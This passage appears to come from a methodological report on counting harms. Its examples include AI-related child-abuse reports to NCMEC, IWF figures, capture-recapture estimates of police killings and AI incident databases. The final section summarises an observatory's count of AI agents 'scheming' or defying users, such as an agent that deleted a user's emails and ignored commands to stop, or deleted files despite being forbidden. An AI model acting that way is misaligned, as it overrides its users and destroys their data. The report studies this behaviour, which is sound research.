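| January–June 2025 | 485,000 | 380,000 | about 105,000 |
| All of 2025 | 1.5 million | 1.1 million | 330,000–400,000 |

The last row gives a range because NCMEC's figures don't quite add up. Subtracting Amazon's reports from the total leaves about 400,000, but NCMEC's breakdown of the remainder comes to only about 330,000. Rounding explains some of the gap.

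Reports with the AI box ticked rose by a factor of 22 between 2024 and 2025, or by a factor of 9 to 11 if Amazon's are excluded. The 9 to 11 range assumes Amazon ticked the box on all its 2024 reports. If it ticked the box on none of them, everyone else filed all 67,000 of that year's AI reports, and their total grew by a factor of 5 or 6.

The half-year figure is less certain. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) gives 440,419 reports for the same six months, not 485,000. Subtracting Amazon's 380,000 from the lower figure leaves about 60,000, which is fewer than the 75,027 reports OpenAI says it filed in that period. Either the three figures come from different ways of counting, or NCMEC didn't class all of OpenAI's reports as AI-related.

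Bloomberg's article corrected one misunderstanding but may have encouraged another. The head of NCMEC's tipline said that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports had come in "really, really small volumes". Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. Two months later, NCMEC released this breakdown of the other companies' 2025 reports:

| What the report concerned | Reports |
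|---|---|
| Known material in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a file through AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chats | over 3,000 |
| Not enough information to tell | over 133,000 |

Few reports clearly involve finished AI-made material, so Pfefferkorn may be right about that category. But more than 180,000 reports concern users who made, held or tried to make such material, which is not a small volume. Some of those attempts presumably failed, and the breakdown doesn't show how many.

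Besides including a million irrelevant reports, the checkbox count misses most AI-made material. NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated from 2023 through 2025, while companies flagged only about 11,000. The staff's count would be a better measure, but NCMEC gives only the three-year total, so it can't show a trend. The staff's count also depends on how many files they have time to review. In 2025 they labeled 14.6 million files, while companies submitted 61.8 million.

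### Who filed the rest

Outside Amazon, the largest known reporters were xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and OpenAI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) gives over 135,000 reports from xAI in 2025. With OpenAI's 75,027 from the first half of that year, the total is about 210,000. If NCMEC classed all of these as AI-related, they made up 53% to 64% of AI-related reports outside Amazon.

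If OpenAI filed as many reports in the second half of 2025 as in the first, everyone else filed between 45,000 and 115,000. The 2024 total without Amazon was about 36,000, including whatever OpenAI and xAI filed that year. So other companies probably filed more reports in 2025, but the increase could have been small.

The growth at OpenAI and xAI may still be real, because their reports mostly concern what users did, whereas Amazon's concerned old files on the web. In WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), OpenAI attributes its increase to both exposure (more users and more products that accept images) and recording (more capacity to review cases). OpenAI may also report the same user or file more than once, which adds to f.

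### Figures for 2026

NCMEC has not published an AI-related total for 2026. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC in June for figures through the first quarter, including a breakdown by company. For now, only the companies' own numbers are available.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for January through June 2026, up 69% from a year earlier. ChatGPT's audience grew faster. It averaged about 425 million weekly users in the first half of 2025, judging by the figures Mengesha and colleagues used for their self-harm estimate, and had passed 900 million by February 2026. On those numbers, reports per user fell by about 20%. The average user may have misused ChatGPT less, or OpenAI may have caught a smaller share of the misuse.

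xAI's reports rose much faster. Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, told the Senate on April 22 that the company had already filed over 127,000 reports that year, about three times its 2025 pace. Some of these may be repeats. By January 10, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users because the originals lacked details that police needed, and it isn't clear how NCMEC counts resubmissions.

Amazon's count should fall sharply because people at the company now check each match from the public web before reporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). If OpenAI and xAI keep up their early-2026 pace, they will file about 670,000 reports between them this year. NCMEC's AI-related total could still fall well below 1.5 million, making the problem appear to shrink, even though these two companies alone would have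 filed more reports than all companies except Amazon combined did in 2025.

### Analysts who choose how much to search

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material online and works to remove it, is much less likely to count false matches because its analysts assess each item against UK law first. But they also decide where to look and for how long. The IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* draws on the charity's own searches as well as reports from the public, industry and police.

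In October 2026, IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for all of 2025. This comparison leaves out videos, which made up over 40% of the AI items IWF found in 2025.

The size and even the direction of the trend depend on what IWF counts. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14% rise in AI images and videos combined for 2025. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports a 26,362% rise in AI videos alone, which implies there were only 13 in 2024. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which may contain many items.

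| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos | about 7,040 (implied) | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Videos | 13 (implied) | 3,443 | up about 26,400% |
| Images | about 7,030 (implied) | 4,586 | down about 35% |
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |

The number of images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, which makes the latest rise look steeper. If IWF finds images at the same pace for the rest of 2026, the year's total will be 180% above 2025 but only 80% above 2024. The fall could mean that offenders had moved to video, that analysts had done so, or that 2024 included a few unusually large finds. Reports contained an average of 36 AI items in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so a handful of large collections could have raised the 2024 total considerably.

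Search effort affects the count directly:

items found = hours spent searching × items found per hour

Suppose analysts find 4,500 images in 1,000 hours. If they search for 1,400 hours the next year and find images at the same rate, they will find 6,300. The count rises by 40% with no sign that the material has become more common. In practice, analysts would probably find fewer images per extra hour, because they are likely to search the most promising places first.

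IWF's *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds in 2025, of which only 491 (0.16%) contained realistic AI material. Because that share is so small, analysts might be able to double the number by shifting a small part of their time to AI material. IWF was also recruiting analysts in October 2026, and if they enlarge the team, later counts may rise for that reason alone.

IWF could separate the two effects by publishing the hours its analysts spend looking for AI material, or by searching a fixed set of sites the same way each year. It could also split its AI figures by whether an item came from its own searches or from someone else's report. Children's reports of faked images of themselves don't depend on analysts' searches, and they too passed the 2025 total within six months. This makes a real rise in 2026 more likely, although those reports include images edited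 without AI. Repeated surveys of young people would be a better check.

### Breaking a total down by reporter

Amazon's effect would have been obvious in July 2025 if the AI-related total had come with a breakdown by company and type of report. An analyst can run the same check on any incident count that has more than one source:

1. List the count from each reporter in both periods.
2. Work out how much of the increase came from the largest contributor.
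3. Recalculate the growth without it.
4. Count how many of the remaining reporters also show a rise.

Amazon's reports to NCMEC rose by 1.07 million and the total rose by 1.43 million, so the second step attributes about 74% of the increase to Amazon. The published figures allow only a rough answer to the third step and almost none to the fourth.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* applies a similar test to an index of AI incidents that averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. Both companies' disclosures include material reported to NCMEC. The index rose by a factor of 3.8 from 2023 to 2025. It rose by a factor of 2.5 without OpenAI's disclosures and by a factor of 5.9 without the AI Incident Database. The index still rises when any one source is removed, but the size of the rise changes. With only the two companies'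 disclosures, it rises by a factor of 146, partly because the companies disclosed so little for 2023.

The same paper also excludes a single bulk action by OpenAI. When the company dropped a feature that let people find shared chats, it automatically deleted the links, and these deletions made up over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative in 2024. Counts of security incidents at AI companies could contain similar bulk entries and need to be checked for them.

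Excluding the largest reporter requires separate evidence that its method changed or that its entries are false. Removing the biggest contributor to a rise nearly always makes the rise look smaller, even if it is real. If one company's image generator had weak safeguards and caused most of the new abuse, removing that company would hide the problem. Such evidence exists for Amazon, which began scanning on a huge scale and later retracted nearly all of its reports. There is no comparable reason to exclude xAI, whose reports may reflect more misuse, better detection or both.

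## Deaths during arrest: estimating what every list missed

Breaking a total down by reporter doesn't show how many events nobody reported. If two lists identify individual cases, analysts can estimate that number from how much the lists overlap, a method called capture-recapture. In 2015, statisticians applied it to two US government lists of people killed by police. They estimated that police killed an average of 928 people a year, that each list included fewer than half of them, and that 28% were on neither. Later counts from news reports suggest that 928 was too low.

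The method would probably do worse on AI incidents, because the main databases draw on much the same news and their overlap would make them look far more complete than they are.

### Two lists of people killed by police

BJS, the agency behind the US crime survey, began its Arrest-Related Deaths (ARD) program in 2003, after Congress called for a record of everyone who dies during an arrest. State coordinators were supposed to find and report the cases. Reporting was voluntary, and as of 2009 seven states and the District of Columbia had yet to take part. The FBI keeps a separate list, the Supplementary Homicide Reports. Police departments voluntarily give it details of each homicide, including killings by officers that the departments consider justified.

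Banks, Couzens and Planty (2015), in *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, compared the two lists for 2003 through 2009 and 2011, the years with ARD data. They counted only deaths from officers' weapons or restraint tactics, not other deaths during arrest such as suicides and overdoses. The ARD list had 3,620 of these killings and the FBI list had 3,385. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, report that 1,681 were on both, so the lists held 5,324 different deaths.

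| | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total over eight years | 7,427 | 9,937 |
| Average per year | 928 | 1,242 |
| Share on the ARD list | 49% | 36% |
| Share on the FBI list | 46% | 34% |
| Share on neither | 28% | 46% |

The estimates differ in how they treat police agencies that appear on neither list. The lower one assumes that officers from these agencies killed nobody. The upper one assumes that they killed people about as often as officers from the agencies that reported.

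### From an overlap to a total

Biologists use capture-recapture to count animals. They might tag some of the fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, then probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake have tags.

Lists work the same way. Suppose list A has a events, list B has b events, and m events are on both. If list B is effectively a random sample of all N events, the share of B's events that are also on A should match the share of all events that are on A:

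m / b = a / N, so N = ab / m

For the police lists, this gives 3,620 × 3,385 / 1,681, or about 7,290. Banks and colleagues got 7,427 because they grouped victims by age and by race or Hispanic origin, estimated each group separately, and added up the results.

The formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when m is zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

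N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

With lists of 30 and 40 events and 3 in common, the simple formula gives 400 and Chapman's gives 317. Neither estimate is precise. Chapman's would be 423 if the lists shared 2 events and 253 if they shared 4. With 1,681 shared deaths, Chapman's correction makes almost no difference.

### Assumptions about the lists

Banks, Couzens and colleagues (2015), in *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment*, the full technical report, set out the assumptions behind the estimate. Breaking them affects the result in different ways:

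- *Closed population.* Both lists must cover the same place, period and type of event. If each list covers some states that the other doesn't, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.
- *Correct matching.* Analysts must recognize when two records describe the same event. Missing a tenth of the true matches raises the estimate by 11% (1 / 0.9). False matches lower it.
- *No false entries.* Duplicates and events that don't belong make a list longer without adding to the overlap, so they raise the estimate.
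- *Independent lists.* Being on one list must not make an event more or less likely to be on the other. If it makes it more likely, the estimate is too low.
- *Equal chances.* Every event must have the same chance of reaching a given list. If some events are easy for both lists to find and others are hard for both, the estimate is again too low.

The technical report also assumes that both lists have the same chance of including an event, but N = ab/m doesn't require this, so one list can be much longer than the other.

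Matching was difficult because the two lists had no names or Social Security numbers in common. The analysts considered only pairs of records with the same police agency, sex and year, and scored each pair on date, age and race or Hispanic origin. They treated a pair as close enough to be the same person if the race matched, the dates were within 30 days and the ages were within five years. They needed this leeway because the FBI's list gives only the month of the report, and its ages tend to cluster at multiples of five.

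Where several pairings were possible, the software chose among them at random, with better matches more likely. The analysts repeated the whole process 1,000 times and included the variation between runs in their margin of error. This accounts for uncertainty about individual matches, but not for a matching rule that is consistently too strict or too loose.

### The lists were probably not independent

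Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the police lists violated the independence assumption, because some state coordinators used the same reporting channels that supply the FBI. Dividing victims by age and race helps only if people within each group have similar chances of being recorded. It does little if both lists are likely to include a shooting in a city center and miss a death in a remote county.

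Lum and Ball work at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that estimates deaths in armed conflicts. They point out that 26 states found arrest-related deaths only through the media. If the FBI was also more likely to hear about well-publicized deaths, the lists would overlap more than independent lists would, making the estimate too low. HRDAG's *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* therefore calls 928 a "bare minimum".

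The effect is easier to see if we calculate the missing deaths directly:

missed = k × (only on A × only on B) / on both

Here k measures how strongly the lists depend on each other. It is the odds that an event on list A is also on list B, divided by the odds that an event not on A is on B. If the lists are independent, k is 1 and the estimate is about 1,966 missed deaths. If k is 2, the estimate of missed deaths doubles and the total rises to about 9,260.

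Two lists aren't enough to estimate k. They give three counts (only on A, only on B, and on both), but there are four unknowns (the total, the reach of each list, and k), so any value of k fits the data equally well.

Lum and Ball took values from their work on Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had at least three lists of killings. Between 68% and 93% of the pairs of lists in each country were positively dependent. They applied those values to the US data and estimated a total of around 10,000 deaths, or 1,250 a year, with 47% on neither list. That total corresponds to a k of about 2.4.

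The direction of this adjustment is more certain than its size. Data from five countries point the same way, and there is a plausible reason for the US lists to do so too. But American police records may not depend on each other as strongly as lists of war deaths do. Colombia is probably the closest comparison, because its lists included one from the national police and another from media and nongovernmental reports.

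### A test against news reports

In 2015, the Guardian ran a database called The Counted, which relied mainly on local news to track people killed by US police. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared the database with death certificates, which have a category for deaths caused by police.

The researchers removed 60 of the Guardian's 1,146 cases because they didn't fit the official definition, such as deaths from domestic violence by officers. They found death records for 991 of the remaining 1,086. About 45% of those records were correctly classified, and the researchers assumed the same rate for the other 95 deaths.

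The table compares their results with those for the government lists, using the simple formula for both. The last row uses k = 2.5, slightly above the dependence that Lum and Ball's total implies.

| | Government lists, eight years | The Counted and death certificates, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 1,681 | 487 |
| Only on the ARD list or The Counted | 1,939 | 599 |
| Only on the FBI list or death certificates | 1,704 | 36 |
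| Estimated on neither | 1,966 | 44 |
| Estimated total | 7,290 | 1,166 |
| Total if k = 2.5 | about 10,240 | about 1,230 |

The Counted included an estimated 93.1% of the deaths, and death certificates correctly identified 44.9%. Because The Counted included nearly all the deaths that the certificates identified, dependence between the lists has much less effect on the total for 2015 than on the total from the government lists. Raising k from 1 to 2.5 adds 6% to the 2015 total and 40% to the government total.

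Feldman and colleagues present 1,233 as the maximum plausible number of deaths, but their case is weak. They adjusted for dependence with a value of 0.93, which they describe as the highest correlation in Lum and Ball's study. In that study, 0.93 appears to be the share of pairs of Kosovo lists that were positively dependent, which doesn't measure how strong the dependence was. Stronger dependence is possible, although even k = 5 would give only about 1,340 deaths.

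The Guardian's 1,086 confirmed cases already exceed the 928 a year that BJS estimated, without any allowance for missed deaths. The periods and definitions differ, so part of the gap could reflect a real increase. But the 2015 total is close to BJS's upper estimate of 1,242 and Lum and Ball's 1,250, which makes it more likely that 928 was too low. (Feldman and colleagues first gave Lum and Ball's figure as 1,500 a year, then fixed it in a *Correction* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017).)

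BJS's upper estimate adjusts for agencies that didn't report, while Lum and Ball's figure adjusts for dependence. Lum and Ball suggest that the missing agencies could add 30% to their total, bringing it to about 1,625 a year. That is well above the estimate for 2015, so making both corrections may overshoot. Alternatively, The Counted may have missed more deaths than Feldman and colleagues estimated, perhaps in rural areas with little local news. Police also supply information to both reporters and coroners, so a death that police conceal could be missing from both lists.

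The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) itself switched to news searches. Its *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16* (2016) identified 1,348 potential arrest-related deaths of all kinds in ten months, or about 135 a month. The old program had averaged 57 a month from 2003 through 2009. Better searching probably explains most of the difference. According to its *BJS Releases Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, open sources alone find most killings by police, but surveys of agencies help find accidents, suicides and deaths from natural causes.

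News reports were a good source here because a killing by police is a public event that leaves a body and usually involves a gunshot. Even death certificates correctly classified 47% of shootings, compared with 14% (10 of 71) of deaths from other causes. Most AI harms are less conspicuous than a police shooting.

### Adding a third list

With three or more lists, analysts can estimate some of the dependence from the data. They usually fit a log-linear model, which predicts how many events appear on each combination of lists. The logarithm of each predicted count is the sum of a starting level, a term for the reach of each list, and a term for the dependence between each pair of lists.

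Three lists give seven counts, and the model with all three pairs has seven terms. It therefore fits the counts exactly, and the number of missed events is

missed = (on all three × only A × only B × only C) / (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

Suppose 200 events are only on list A, 150 only on B and 100 only on C. Another 95 are on exactly two lists, with 40 on A and B, 30 on A and C, and 25 on B and C. Ten are on all three. The lists hold 555 different events, and the formula gives an estimate of 1,000 missed events, for a total of 1,555. Using only two lists at a time would give lower totals, between 1,061 and 1,260, because in each pair, events on one list are more likely to be on the other.

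The result is sensitive to small errors, since one more event on all three lists would raise the estimate of missed events by 100. The model also assumes that lists A and B depend on each other equally strongly whether or not an event is on list C, which no amount of data from three lists can test. A fourth list would give 15 counts for a model with 11 terms, leaving some room to check the model's fit. But the analyst would still have to assume that events on no list follow the same pattern as the others.

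The statistician Anne Chao proposed a more cautious estimate that allows some events to be harder to find than others. If t lists hold D different events, of which s are on exactly one list and d on exactly two, then

N ≥ D + ((t − 1) / t) × s² / (2d)

In the example, this gives at least 1,266 events (555 + 2/3 × 450² / 190). If many events reached only one list, others probably reached none. Events harder to find than these would add to the total, so the result is a lower bound.

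The estimate is a lower bound only if the lists are otherwise independent, they are about equally thorough, and their entries are correct. Unmatched duplicates add to s, which can push the estimate above the true total.

### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

In 2014, the statistician Bernard Silverman used this approach for the UK Home Office in *Modern Slavery*. He estimated that the UK had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013, compared with 2,744 known to the authorities and charities whose records he used. The estimate became part of the government's case for new legislation.

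*On the Unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation for Estimating the Number of Potential Victims of Modern Slavery in the UK* (Whitehead et al., 2019) argued that the data didn't meet the method's assumptions, so the result wasn't reliable. Such records could break those assumptions because two lists overlap too much if a charity refers victims to the police, and too little if one agency takes over a case and the victim has no further contact with others. Most victims in the data were on only one list, so the estimated total depended on a small number of overlaps.

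Silverman returned to the problem in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* (2020). He found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model might select one of them. He also developed a Bayesian method that gave more stable results on the data he tried. A stable estimate depends less on the analyst's choice of model, but it can still be wrong, because several models can share the same wrong assumption about unseen victims.

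*On the reliability of multiple systems estimation for the quantification of modern slavery* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) tests the method more directly, by checking how well it recovers the size of subsets of the data whose true total is known. For example, an analyst can treat everyone on a police list as the whole population and use the other lists to estimate its size. This can expose a method that fails, but one that passes may still miss victims who had no contact with any agency.

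### Using the overlap to check a trend

Suppose list A has 300 events in one year, list B has 400, and 60 are on both. The estimated total is 300 × 400 / 60 = 2,000. The next year, the lists have 450 and 600 events, with 135 on both, and the estimate is again 2,000.

Each list grew by half, and a merged database would have grown by 43%, from 640 events to 915, but the estimated total number of events did not change. The lists grew because recording improved, from 15% to 22.5% of events on list A and from 20% to 30% on list B.

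If the number of events had grown by half and each list had kept recording the same share, the overlap would also have grown by half, from 60 to 90, and the estimate would have been 3,000. Instead, the overlap grew by a factor of 2.25 because each event was 1.5 times as likely to appear on each list (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25).

Even if every assumption holds, chance leaves the change in the total uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 28%. These lists could therefore rule out a 50% increase in harm, but not a 20% one.

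The police data provide a real example. The ARD program recorded an average of 419 killings a year from 2003 through 2009 and 689 in 2011, a rise of 65%. BJS had started to find cases through web searches and Google Alerts, and the increase was one reason it suspended the program for review. Banks and colleagues estimate about 1,000 killings in 2011. Their eight-year total implies an average of roughly 920 for the earlier years, so the estimate rose by only about 9%. Most of the recorded increase came from better coverage, as the share of estimated killings that the program recorded went from about 46% to 69%.

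The 9% is uncertain because the web searches may have changed how the two lists depend on each other. If the searches mostly added well-publicized deaths that the FBI was also likely to hear about, the estimate for 2011 is too low compared with earlier years.

### When both lists depend on the news

Shared news coverage would cause a much larger error for AI incidents. Suppose 2,000 harmful events happen in a year. Of these, 500 are newsworthy, and each of the two databases has a 50% chance of recording any one of them. The other 1,500 are obscure, and each database has a 5% chance of recording any one of those. For any particular event, whether one database records it doesn't change the chance that the other does.

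Each database would be expected to record 250 newsworthy events and 75 obscure ones, for a total of 325. About 129 would be on both (500 × 0.5² + 1,500 × 0.05² = 128.75). The estimate is then

325 × 325 / 128.75 ≈ 820

The true total is 2,000. Each database holds 16% of all events, but the formula implies that it holds about 40%, because 125 of the 129 shared events are newsworthy, although only a quarter of all events are.

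In theory, estimating newsworthy and obscure events separately would solve the problem, since the estimates would be 500 and 1,500. But an analyst would need to know which events were unlikely to be reported, and the estimate for obscure events would be based on only about four shared events.

As with any incomplete record, a constant bias would leave the trend intact. The table shows what can happen when the bias changes.

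| Scenario | Events on each list | On both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 325 | 129 | 820 | 2,000 |
| Obscure events stay the same, but their chance of being recorded rises to 15% | 475 | 159 | 1,421 | 2,000 |
| Obscure events double, with the same 5% chance | 400 | 133 | 1,208 | 3,500 |

The estimate rises by 73% when harm hasn't changed, but by only 47% when harm has risen by 75%. Capture-recapture can therefore show a surge in a neglected kind of AI failure when reporters have only become more interested in it.

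The method also leaves out events that have no chance of reaching either list. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in the AIID and three in the OECD's monitor. If all three were among the six, Chapman's formula would give an estimate of 6 cases in total. If only one was, it would give 13. Mengesha and colleagues also used OpenAI's figures to estimate that roughly 4 million conversations included a bad reply, which is far more than either total.

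### Overlap between AI databases

Capture-recapture isn't a standard tool for counting AI incidents. Researchers have merged several databases, mainly to build larger collections rather than to estimate what all of them missed. There is also direct evidence that the databases aren't independent.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AIID, which held 657 incidents as of May 2024, with the AIAAIC Repository, which held 905. AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AIID's incidents. The AIID's most common sources were large British and American outlets, led by the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times. AIAAIC doesn't record its sources in a comparable way, so Agarwal and Nene couldn't measure how many sources the two databases shared.

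Even 25 shared submissions could change the estimate. With 200 incidents in common, the two databases would give an estimated total of about 2,970. If the AIID would not have had those 25 without AIAAIC's help, removing them leaves 632 incidents in the AIID and 175 in common, and the estimate rises by 10% to about 3,270.

Copying on a larger scale could create a false trend. The earlier lists had 300 and 400 events, with 60 in common. If the editors of list B start to copy from list A half of the 240 events they had missed, B grows to 520 events and the overlap to 180. The estimate then drops from 2,000 to 867 only because the editors changed their habits.

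*Whose Risks Count?* has the largest merged collection, which combines the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. It contains 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC, which people compile by hand, together account for 2,872 of these. The other 6,129, about two-thirds of the total, appear only in the OECD's monitor.

These figures don't show how many of the 2,872 incidents were also in the OECD's monitor, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that number:

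| Incidents also in the OECD's monitor | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 500 | about 38,000 |
| 1,000 | about 20,500 |
| 2,000 | about 11,700 |

The merging method also affects the overlap. The researchers used a language model to decide which records described the same incident, mainly comparing records with similar text and dates within 45 days of each other. They told it to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge would erase an incident, while a missed merge would only leave a duplicate. This caution is sensible for building a collection, but it makes the overlap too small and the capture-recapture estimate too high. If the lists really shared 2,000 incidents and the model missed a tenth of them, the estimate would rise from about 11,700 to 13,000.

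Relying on lists that draw on the same news lowers the estimate, while missed matches and duplicates raise it. The result would be a safe minimum only if researchers had first cleaned and matched the records carefully. Agarwal and Nene found that the AIID and AIAAIC had only six data fields in common, such as the title, date and developer, which makes matching harder than it needs to be.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* merged incidents involving children from the same three sources. After removing duplicates, it attributes 1,143 incidents to the OECD's monitor, 141 to AIAAIC and 47 to the AIID. Because it assigns each incident to a single source, we can't calculate the overlap between sources from these numbers. The AIID may also have recorded more than 47 such incidents, since some of its entries could have been removed as duplicates of another source's.

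Researchers who merge databases could fix this by publishing the number of incidents on each combination of lists, broken down by year and type of harm. Three databases would give seven counts for each type of harm in each year. Analysts could then see whether overlap was growing faster than the lists, as it would if recording improved.

Estimates would be more reliable if the lists drew on different kinds of sources, such as newspapers and death certificates. For deaths linked to chatbots, researchers could compare news reports with coroners' files. These wouldn't be fully independent either, because a family that shows chat logs to a coroner may also show them to a reporter. But coroners investigate many deaths that never make the news, so their files could include cases missing from every news-based database.

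## Loss-of-control reports on X: comparing one trend with another

Capture-recapture needs at least two lists of the same kind of event. An analyst with only one list can check its trend against a comparison series, a second count that should share its reporting changes but not its real trend. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, did this with posts on X in which users show an AI system acting against their instructions. Between late 2025 and early 2026, the number of such incidents rose almost fivefold, while related posts rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about AI therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But people may also have been using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, more often, and the comparison can't separate that from a change in how the agents behave.

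### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

CLTR runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe its method and its results for October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026. They look for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its user or developer doesn't share. They also count behavior that is only covert or only against someone's wishes, such as a coding agent deleting files despite being forbidden to.

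1. *Search.* Software collects posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehavior or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. *First screening.* A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep borderline ones.
3. *Scoring.* A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each remaining post and its images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. For a score of 5, the post must include a transcript or screenshot, and an ordinary error must be a less likely explanation than scheming or something close to it.
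4. *Removing duplicates.* The researchers drop experiments, and software groups posts that seem to describe the same event. They then review every group of three or more posts, for which they list Claude Opus 4.6 as their tool.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Reports that passed the first screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports (score of 5 or more) | 895 | 0.5% |
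| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify, so a slightly stricter or more lenient model could change the total a lot.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on the kappa scale that the MIT tracker's researchers also used, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. These are good results, but the researchers picked the 52 posts partly to include examples of each behavior. In real use, only about one report in 200 scores 5 or more, so if the model wrongly gave a 5 to one report in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 credible reports would be false positives. Experts could measure this error rate by rating a random sample of the reports that scored 5 or more.

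Removing duplicates made a large difference. One case, in which an agent deleted a user's emails and ignored commands to stop, produced 112 of the 895 credible reports. Some duplicates remain, because the final total includes five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, though the paper describes one as a roundup and two as later reports of events already on the list. A few errors like this wouldn't explain a fivefold rise.

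Other collections of such cases are much smaller. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogs 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the AI Incident Database contains only a small fraction of the observatory's incidents because technical failures that cause no deaths rarely make the news.

### What the comparison removes

The table compares the first and last 32 days of the study.

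| Count | Oct. 12–Nov. 12, 2025 | Feb. 9–March 12, 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 |
| Reports that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the last two rows as baselines to check whether incidents simply grew along with discussion of AI. Incidents grew almost three times as much as related reports (4.9 / 1.7 = 2.9).

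The division removes anything that changes both counts by the same proportion. For example, more people interested in AI may have joined X. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the researchers must have scored the October posts months after users wrote them. If they also collected those posts late, some would already have been deleted, but this would probably lower both October counts by a similar proportion.

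To see what remains, we can split the recording probability p into two parts. Let a be how readily people on X post about AI misbehavior, and b the chance that such a post contains good enough evidence to count. If the number of related reports changes only because a changes, then

growth in E × h × b = 4.9 / 1.7 = 2.9

The 2.9 still combines exposure, harm per use and the quality of the evidence.

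Dividing may also remove too much. If agents really do misbehave more, people will post about it more, so real incidents could have caused part of the 1.7-fold rise in reports. General complaints about AI should be less sensitive to this, and dividing by their growth gives 3.9. (The paper's appendix puts that growth at 1.39 rather than 1.3, which lowers the result to 3.5.)

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a regression to the daily counts. Incidents grew by about 47% a month, or by about 27% a month after adjusting for both comparison series. The adjusted rate compounds to a factor of 2.6 over the roughly four months between the midpoints of the first and last periods, close to the simpler estimate. The adjusted trend remains statistically significant when the model allows for uneven daily counts (p = 0.006). Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the trend, but the test can't show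 whether worse behavior, more use or better evidence caused it.

### What the comparison leaves in

At least four other changes could raise the number of incidents faster than the number of related posts.

| Possible cause | Do Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede it? | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| More use of agents | Yes | Monthly agent runs or hours of use, from AI companies |
| Better evidence in posts | Yes | A regular survey of users, including those who don't post |
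| A popular new product | Partly; they list new products but don't test their effect | Monthly incidents for each product |
| Copying after a famous case | Not specifically, only changes in reporting generally | Daily counts before and after the case, by date of event and date of post |

An agent that works for an hour with access to someone's files has more chances to disobey than a chatbot that answers one question. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list ten models and agent tools that came out during the study. Tech Jack Solutions, a company blog, argues that the fivefold rise closely tracks businesses' adoption of agents.

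A tripling of agent use in those four months could explain the whole 2.9-fold increase. If agent use doubled and posts became 20% more likely to contain good evidence, harm per use would have risen by about 21% (2.9 / (2 × 1.2) = 1.21). Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, but this figure doesn't show how fast the number had grown since October.

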